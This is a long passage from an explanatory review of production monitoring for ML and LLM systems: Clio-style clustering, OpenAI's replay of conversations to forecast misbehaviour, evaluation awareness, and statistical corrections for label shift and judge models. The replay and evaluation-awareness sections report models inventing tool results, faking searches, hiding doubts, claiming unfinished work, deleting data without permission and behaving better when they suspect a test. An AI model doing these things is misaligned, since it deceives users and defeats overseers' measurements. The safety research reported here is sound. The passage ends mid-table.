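Ratings show which labels deserve attention. Among 5,293 rated requests, seven dimensions gave a consistent if small improvement in predicting whether the user would approve: sentiment, intent, emotion, subject, creativity, formality and length in words. Single labels were more informative. Users whose requests expressed frustration gave a thumbs-down 93% of the time, and requests for summaries got a thumbs-up 51% of the time, against an average of 27%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the average for this dataset as 70.5%, apparently because it swapped the figures for two datasets.)

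Users may be frustrated because they got a bad answer earlier, so the link with frustration doesn't mean that an angry tone causes bad answers. In most products, few users rate answers, and those who do may not resemble the rest.

In a second example, Microsoft examined 2,346 rated questions about existing Excel files and found more complaints when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, but they gave engineers features to investigate. To save space, the software had been removing formulas and information about sorting before passing the file to the model. After engineers restored both, the assistant gave satisfactory answers in 8 of 20 sampled cases that had previously failed. On related questions from public benchmarks, accuracy rose by 17 to 56 percentage points, depending on the feature.

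### Clio finds its own categories

ProxyDrift is limited to the labels its designers chose. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) starts without a list of topics. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. The system embeds the descriptions, groups them with k-means, and has a model name and summarise each group. It then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Anthropic contrasts this with evaluations that rely on knowing in advance what to look for.

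Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model then removes summaries that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups from 5,000 conversations, but they offer no formal guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

In a test on 19,476 conversations that models wrote on known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The test is partly circular, like ProxyDrift's, because conversations written to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones. The method is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

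Clio also shows the risk of testing on conversations from another product's users. Coding was common in Claude's traffic and in two public collections, but one of those collections, WildChat, had many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had more conversations that tested the limits of models. A team that built its test set from either collection would get that collection's mix of requests.

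| | ProxyDrift | Clio |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Fixed by the designers | Found in the conversations |
| Comparing one week with another | Direct, because the labels stay the same | Requires sorting both weeks into the same groups |
| A new topic | Falls under "other" or a label that fits badly | Can form its own group |
| A rare topic | Counts if it has a label | Disappears if the group is too small |
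| New test queries | Generated from the labels | Written separately |

A team can use the two approaches together. A Clio-style search might find a new group of the shop's customers asking about repairs. The team could then add "repairs" to its fixed labels, relabel the test set and track the topic's share each week. A growing share of requests labelled "other" would be a sign to search again.

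## Replaying production conversations through a new model before release

Before a company replaces its model, it can have the new model answer users' messages from conversations with the old one and have a program grade the answers. Software can often process these conversations even when staff aren't allowed to read them. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on ChatGPT. Three of the researchers described an earlier version on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025.

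The method estimates how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, which deliberately hard tests can't measure.

### How a replay works

1. **Sample.** Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. **Cut and answer.** It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest. The new model, called the candidate, then writes the next answer.
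3. **Search.** An automated audit looks through the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Predict.** The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for a grading model and counts. If 30 of 100,000 answers contain harassment, the prediction is 30 per 100,000.
5. **Check.** After release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model, and the team publishes how close its predictions came.

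The replay stops after one answer because the user's next logged message was a reply to the old model. If only the old model's answer included a request for an order number, the user's reply with that number would make no sense after the new model's answer. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

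Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception or poor conduct, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

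They compared the replays with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, covering nine of the categories. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

The researchers compared replays of the old and new models to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. For hate, the replays produced 14.3 cases per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 and 25.1 with GPT-5.4, so they predicted a rise. The live rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The replay rates were too low for both models, but the predicted direction was correct.

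The nine categories and three changes of model give 27 cases in which both methods made a prediction:

| Change in the live rate | Cases | Replay right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The replays did better only on the larger changes, though these matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. Three of the hard prompts' six errors on the larger changes concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The replays also covered the other 11 categories without needing prompts written for them. Across all 20 categories, they predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

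### Predicting the rate itself

Estimating the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 predictions for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weak evidence of accuracy because some categories are always far more common than others. Sexual content occurred more than 20 times as often as extremism under every model, so even a crude forecast would produce a high correlation.

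The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. These are rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
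| Presenting facts as true despite contrary reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This behaviour was forecast to almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Overall, the replays predicted no better than assuming that nothing would change. They came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The score measured how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, so it heavily penalised large errors in common categories. Calculator hacking and false facts together accounted for more than four-fifths of the replays' losses relative to the no-change assumption.

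Williams and colleagues point out that the replays did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. In the nine steadier categories, the replays came closer in only three. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and a company can't know beforehand which categories will change.

The replays came closer than the hard prompts in six of nine categories. The strength of this evidence depends on when the researchers made each forecast. They registered their first predictions in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and, on 20 April, registered the new predictions shown in the table. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

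The original predictions did not significantly outperform the hard prompts (p = 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large 13% of the time). The revised predictions did, and their p-value was 0.006. The researchers then fixed a programming error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, which raised that p-value to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they don't regard the advantage as confirmed.

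### Finding misbehaviour nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit later found it in a replay of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have caught it before release. GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour in its own answers during the replay, so the old conversations did not need to contain it.

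For GPT-5.4, the audit of live conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculated that a behaviour occurring about 3 times per 100,000 answers would almost certainly appear at least ten times in their sample of 700,000. They also assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. The calculator-hacking result supports this assumption but cannot establish it, because it is one success with a fairly common behaviour.

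### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay treats the model differently from the live product, or because users' conversations have changed. The first is environment error and the second is conversation-mix error. Williams and colleagues separated them with three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against its live answers | Environment error |
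| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | Conversation-mix error |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against its live answers | Full forecast error |

The full error is the product of the other two:

predicted / live = (replay on old conversations / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / live)

Suppose a behaviour's live rate is 30, replaying the model on its own conversations gives 10, and replaying it on older conversations gives 15. The replay environment lowers the estimate to a third of the live rate, and using older conversations then raises it by 50%, so the forecast is half the live rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, a good forecast doesn't prove that the replay is realistic.

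For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. With a perfect one, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed at least an eightfold error to it. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay ran the model with a different program from the one used in production. They have since fixed this. A bank that computes a feature with two sets of code has the same kind of fault, and a team can find either by running one model on the same cases in both environments.

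Conversation-mix error includes changes in what users ask. It also arises because old conversations contain the previous model's answers, which the candidate receives as its own earlier turns.

More recent conversations might reduce this error. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January 2026, nearly six weeks before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. Weekly rates for the typical category varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users may not have caused all the variation. A long sampling period covers more seasonal patterns, but the results suggest that the newest traffic is a better guide.

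### Checking later forecasts

OpenAI still publishes estimates from replays in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations and warned that both the traffic and its own processing change over time.

That second kind of drift kept OpenAI from properly checking its GPT-5.5 predictions. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its replay software too much to compare those predictions fairly with the live rates. To check its forecasts, a company needs to keep the old grader and software running until the results arrive, even if it has built better versions.

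OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median environment error of 1.5-fold. Some gaps were too large to be due to chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories, so some apparent changes may be false alarms.

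### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools to read files, run programs or contact other services. Replaying its work exactly would mean restoring every system those tools used to its earlier state. Connecting the new model to live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data. If a shop's assistant can issue refunds, a replay connected to the live payment system could refund customers a second time.

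Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They worked with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and supplied the simulator with four kinds of help:

- **The original session.** If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the same result, including any error.
- **The code as it then stood.** The simulator can run commands on an isolated copy.
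- **Past tool calls and their results.** These show what a real response looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up without changing anything.

The realism test gave a judge model the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and the judge had to pick the real one. If the imitation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same flaws. According to OpenAI's system cards, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, used as the judge, picked the simulated session in 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so a stronger judge can apparently still detect some differences.

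Even so, the method has produced useful warnings. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, replays suggested that it would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for such actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to plausibly be chance, but both counts depend on what the monitoring model flags.

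### Evaluation awareness as a result of skew

Test data that differ from production data also give a model clues that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test measures behavior that users won't see. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether models act as their developers intend.

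A test can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real use and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, it misbehaves in about 0.12% of all test conversations. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in about 1.9% of all real conversations. The test therefore understates the real rate by a factor of about 16, even if its requests are otherwise no easier than real ones.

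Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing conversations to GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.2's role here is similar to that of the classifier that tells development data from production data, except that it was not trained for the task.

| Source of the conversations | Labelled as tests |
|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |
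| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |

The detector relied mainly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked might not mention the possibility in its reasoning otherwise. So the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for passages about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such passages in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in the replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

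Replays involving tools have been less convincing. In the Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about grading or oversight at almost the same rate in production and replay. When it excluded every task in which either model mentioned suspecting a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't exclude cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

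Unexpected events can also make a model suspicious in real use. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gave the examples of a tool that returns an error and a file that has changed since the model last read it. Removing all such events from a replay would therefore make it less realistic.

### Traces of the previous model

The close match between 5.1% and 5.38% comes from replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. A candidate model has no conversations of its own before release, so it must continue another model's. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this difference matters.

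Six models each judged coding sessions produced by all six, with about 50 sessions for each pairing. Although all the sessions were real use, the identity of the model that wrote them explained 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores for how test-like they seemed. Every judge rated the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The models' writing style accounted for more of this effect than the tasks users had given them.

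The researchers then tried the replay method from OpenAI's 2025 post. They removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judging model write new ones. The original model's identity still explained 8.4–11.3% of the variation, and removing more messages did not steadily reduce this share. Replacing the last answer therefore does not remove the traces the original model left earlier in the conversation.

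These results don't refute OpenAI's forecasts. Li and colleagues measured how much a conversation seems like a test to a model that is asked about it, not whether the traces change the model's behaviour. They also recommend using real conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI did by replaying one GPT-5 model's conversations through the next. Within that family, using older conversations changed the estimated rates for GPT-5.4 by at most a factor of 2.5. The effect could be larger for a company that replays a competitor's conversations or is releasing its first model.

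Li and colleagues offer a statistical correction for cases where same-family conversations are unavailable. They adjust the scores of each group of conversations towards the level and spread found in the judge's own family, then take a weighted average of the adjusted score (10%) and the original score (90%). For the six models they checked, this brought the measured ability to recognise tests closer to the result with same-family data. The correction improves only the measurement of evaluation awareness, not the realism of the replayed conversations.

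### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

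Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat, despite the age of its data, reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in live use. However, about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

The public data were least useful for the six categories most closely connected with agents, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than elsewhere. The size of the difference is uncertain, because this figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. Short chats with few tools are still unlikely to be a good basis for predicting how an agent will behave.

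Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main study, a difference that could be chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because without seeing the reasoning, a grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the results agreed closely with those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions. They also warn that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models.

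### Consent and the conversations left out

OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to improve its models with their data. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and the researchers published only totals and statistical comparisons. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' ChatGPT use, API requests and conversations with attached files.

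These exclusions make the sample less representative. People who refuse to share their data may discuss more sensitive subjects, and a model that handles ordinary questions well could respond poorly to those users without affecting the forecast. The check after release would not detect this because it covers the same group of users. A change in privacy settings could also alter who is in the sample and make the rates appear to change.

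WildChat's users, in contrast, agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll call for more public collections with this kind of consent, including long sessions with tools. They also want companies to check these collections against private data. Such collections would help outside auditors, but people who agree to publication may be even less typical than those who let a company use their chats privately.

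### Rare failures and new abilities

Like any random sample, a replay can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Smaller teams can miss behaviours that are much more common than that. If the shop replayed 1,000 conversations before switching to a new model, it would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, but a behaviour as common as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking would have only a 30% chance of appearing even once.

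Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failure is likely and weighting the results. This helps if the team can guess which conversations those are, but not when a new ability leads to requests that no earlier user made. For example, if the new model is the first that can book flights, conversations with the old one contain no bookings to replay. Users may also trust a more capable model with riskier work, so traffic can change even where the product looks the same.

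The forecast can also look accurate when the grader misses the same kinds of deception in both the replay and the live conversations, since the same grader scores both. Many of the categories depend on a model's written reasoning to show its intent, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. A lower rate in a replay could therefore mean that a new model misbehaves less or that the grader misses more of its misbehaviour.

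## Estimating live quality when correct answers are late or missing

A replay forecasts how a new model will behave, but the team still has to find out how well it works once it is live. The correct answers often arrive late, as with the bank's loan defaults, or never, as when a customer doesn't report wrong advice from the shop's assistant. Live inputs are available immediately, so teams tend to watch those instead. But Naveed and colleagues point out that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences. Only two of their 94 sources monitored concept drift.

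### Why live inputs cannot show the loss by themselves

Suppose a spam filter flags every message that contains a link. Half of the development messages are spam, and links appear in 90% of the spam and 30% of the good mail. The filter is therefore right 80% of the time, and 60% of messages have a link. In production, only 36% of messages have one. Two explanations fit this change equally well:

| What stayed the same | Spam in live mail | Live accuracy |
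|---|---|---|
| How likely a message is to be spam, given whether it has a link (covariate shift) | 35% | 83% |
| How often spam and good mail contain links (label shift) | 10% | 72% |

The live inputs are identical in both rows, yet accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that a team cannot work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in production without an assumption about the shift, even if it knows the development distribution and the distribution of live inputs exactly. The assumption must leave only one possible P(y|x) in production. A method that is right under covariate shift will therefore be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

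### Splitting the shop's ten-point loss

The shop's assistant scored 90% in testing and 80% on a graded sample of live answers. To find out how much of the loss came from the new mix of requests, the team can assume that accuracy within each type stayed the same and reweight the test results. Each type's weight is its live share divided by its test share:

| Type of request | Test share | Weight | Test accuracy | Contribution to the estimate |
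|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 0.8 | 95% | 38.0 |
| Delivery | 30% | 1 | 90% | 27.0 |
| Returns | 15% | 1 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Legal | 5% | 3 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Total | | | | 84.5% |

The changed mix accounts for 5.5 of the ten lost points. The other 4.5 must come from lower scores within the types. The live system may prepare requests differently, customers may ask harder questions about the same subjects, or the right answers may have changed. Stricter grading of the live sample would also lower the scores.

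The weight of 3 also triples the influence of the legal cases, which are the scarcest. If the test set has 200 requests, only ten are legal questions, and the assistant got four of them right. A 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on legal questions runs from 17% to 69%, so the reweighted estimate could be anywhere from 81% to 89%. Causes other than the mix could then account for one to nine of the lost points. With 100 legal test cases, the estimate would be uncertain by about 1.4 points either way.

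If staff note the type of each live request they grade, they can locate the remaining loss. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard two-part formula. With q and p for a type's shares in development and production, and L for its error rate, it becomes

change in error = Σ (p − q) · L_dev + Σ p · (L_prod − L_dev)

The first sum is the shop's 5.5 points. Suppose staff find that live accuracy is 80% for both delivery and returns and unchanged for the other two types. Delivery then contributes 30% × 10 = 3 points to the second sum and returns contribute 15% × 10 = 1.5 points, which together account for the 4.5 points. The paper's method searches for the groups with the largest losses, after an expert has set the minimum group size and the minimum loss worth attention.

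### Correcting for new frequencies of the right answers

When label shift is the more plausible assumption, a team can estimate the new frequencies from the model's own predictions. If the spam filter flags a share c of spam and a share a of good mail, and s is the share of spam in live mail, then

share flagged = c · s + a · (1 − s)

s = (share flagged − a) / (c − a)

The development data give c = 90% and a = 30%. The live filter flags 36% of messages, so s = (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 10%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to label live messages.

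Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of answers. Let C be a table in which each entry C_ij is the share of development cases where the model predicted i and the right answer was j. Let m list the share of live cases with each prediction. The weights are then

w = C⁻¹ · m

The team recalculates its test score, weighting each test example by how common its correct answer is in production divided by how common that answer is in the test data.

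The method needs three assumptions. The change must be a pure label shift, every answer that occurs in production must also occur in the development data, and the model's predictions must distinguish the answers well enough for C to have an inverse. The model can still be inaccurate. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Using invented rates, if it catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients, about 6.2% of patients actually have pneumonia.

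In tests on handwritten digits, the estimates improved faster with more data than those of an earlier method, which could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. The shifts in these tests changed only how often each digit appeared, so the main assumption, that nothing else changes, was certain to hold. On real data, a team can check this assumption by reweighting the development inputs and comparing them with the live ones. If the two still differ by more than chance would explain, something other than the frequencies has changed.

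The shop's assistant does not choose its answers from a fixed list, so this correction cannot estimate its accuracy directly. But if a classifier sorted the live requests into the four types, the same formula could correct the estimate of each type's share of live requests for the classifier's mistakes.

### Using the model's confidence

Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its answers. Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right. To match the 100 errors, the team finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of those cases fall below, say 0.62. If 170 of the next 1,000 live cases fall below 0.62, the estimated live accuracy is 83%. The method assumes only that the number of cases below the threshold will still equal the number of errors after the data shifts, not that they are the same cases.

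The researchers compared this with simply averaging the model's confidence. These are the average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for the version that scores confidence by how concentrated the probabilities are:

| Live data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected or redrawn pictures of familiar objects (ImageNet) | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
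| Online comments | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Living things, subtypes seen in training | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.9 |

Thresholding did better in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large to base a decision on, and it occurred where a team would most need a warning. A classifier can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing several models' answers has the same weakness, since their agreement can rise even when they are consistently wrong. It proposes using a large general-purpose model as an outside source of evidence.

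Confidence is harder to use with a chat assistant. Many providers do not return token probabilities, and a low probability may mean only that a correct answer could be worded in several ways.

### Matching the repair to the kind of loss

With a modest number of labelled live cases, a team can do more than estimate the loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide it into three terms. They first define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both development and production. They find these inputs by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and favouring the cases it cannot place. Then

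L_prod − L_dev = (S_dev − L_dev) + (S_prod − S_dev) + (L_prod − S_prod)

where L_dev and L_prod are the model's average losses on the two datasets. S_dev and S_prod are its losses on the shared inputs, scored with the development and the production answers.

| Term | What a large value means | Repair to consider |
|---|---|---|
| S_dev − L_dev | Hard cases already in the training data have become more common | Reweight the existing data |
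| S_prod − S_dev | Similar inputs now have different right answers | Add a missing variable or label new data |
| L_prod − S_prod | The model does badly on inputs it rarely or never saw | Collect examples of those inputs |

The middle term is restricted to inputs that occur in both development and production, because a team cannot tell whether the right answer has changed for an input that occurs in only one of them.

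Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to the middle term. The researchers had left education out of the data, and Marylanders are on average better educated. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland reached 70%.

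Two further tests concerned age. In the first, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right 66% of the time on the general population. The third term was the largest, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the second, young people were overrepresented in the training data but were not the only group. The first term was larger than before, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In all three cases the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew the right repair in advance, whereas a team with a real failure has to guess which variable is missing.

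### Information a language model cannot observe

The tests of label-shift correction and thresholded confidence used image and text classifiers much smaller than today's assistants. Evidence from larger language models suggests that adjusting for visible differences often leaves an estimate too optimistic.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) explain in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that some relevant facts are missing from the text, such as who wrote it, and others are lost when a model turns the text into numbers. For example, if the shop's new customers more often ask "Can I return this?" about gifts, reweighting by the words of the message will not reveal the change.

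Researchers tested a standard adjustment, which combines reweighting with a prediction of the outcome from the text, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The development data were competition mathematics problems that were probably in the model's training data. The new data were altered versions of the same problems. Some changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the reasoning. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both kinds, and more so when the reasoning had changed.

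Lin and colleagues therefore calculate a worst case:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data provide σ, which measures how poorly the visible variables predict the loss, and ν, which grows as the two sets of texts overlap less. The other three factors describe the hidden variables: C_Y measures how much they would add to the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would add to the weights, and ρ measures how closely the two additions are related. A team can't calculate these three without the missing information, but it can get a rough idea by hiding a variable it does have and seeing how much explanatory power it loses. Together, the five factors give a range of plausible losses, whose width depends on a judgement about what might be missing.

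A rough ranking of request groups by accuracy may be enough for a team to choose which groups its staff should grade first. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) had language models predict which answers from four text classifiers were wrong. Across 15 domains of product reviews and offensive-language data, these predictions ranked the domains by accuracy better than measures of drift did. The ranking was more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the predicted errors matched the real ones.

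### Correcting a judge model with human grades

Most teams with a language-model application can have a judge model grade live answers cheaply. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, and θ is the true accuracy, then the share of all answers it accepts is θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · b. This is the same equation as for the spam filter, and the raw share accepted generally differs from θ.

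Prediction-powered inference corrects the score by measuring the judge's average error on a small sample that people have also graded:

estimated accuracy = judge's acceptance rate − average of (judge's grade − human grade)

Suppose the judge accepts 86% of 10,000 live answers from the shop. Staff grade another 200 chosen at random and compare their grades with the judge's. The judge accepts 16 answers that staff reject and rejects four that staff accept. Its acceptance rate on this sample is therefore 12 in 200, or six percentage points, higher than the staff's, so the corrected estimate for the live answers is 80%.

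*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. With p for the judge's acceptance rate, n answers graded by the judge alone and m graded by both, it is

p(1 − p)/n + (rate of disagreement − bias²)/m

For the shop, this gives a margin of about 4.4 points either way at 95% confidence. The 200 human grades alone would give 5.5, so adding the judge narrows the margin about as much as 120 extra human grades would. Having the judge grade a million answers would barely narrow it further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades. If the judge disagreed with staff often enough, the correction would add more noise than it removed. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight.

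*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people grade individual documents but each score covers a whole query. Its evaluation included a live A/B test.

The human grades have to come from the same system and traffic as the judge's grades. A team may want to save work by reusing the acceptance rates it measured earlier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction based on q₁ and b remains valid when the data changes if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

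*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail when the answers come from a different model. Fiedler measures a judge by J = q₁ − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose grades carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by J, so at 0.09 a one-point error becomes an error of about 11 points. In one comparison, the reused correction ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

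The shop could make this mistake when it changes models. Suppose its judge accepts 90% of the old model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The new model's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 50% of them, while still accepting 90% of its right answers. If the true accuracies are 82% for the old model and 80% for the new one, applying the old model's correction to both gives estimates of 82% for the old model and 87% for the new one. The team would conclude that quality had improved by five points when it had fallen by two. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them.

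### When the judge or the graders change

A judge model's scores can also change when the system it grades stays the same. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the retailer Target uses to monitor its recommendations and search results. A judge model scores each recommended product from 1 to 10, and low scores raise an alarm. Engineers rewrote the response format and scoring instructions to suit one judge, o3, but left the task description unchanged. The researchers then compared three judges on about 420 human-labelled product pairs.

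They used AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen good pair above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
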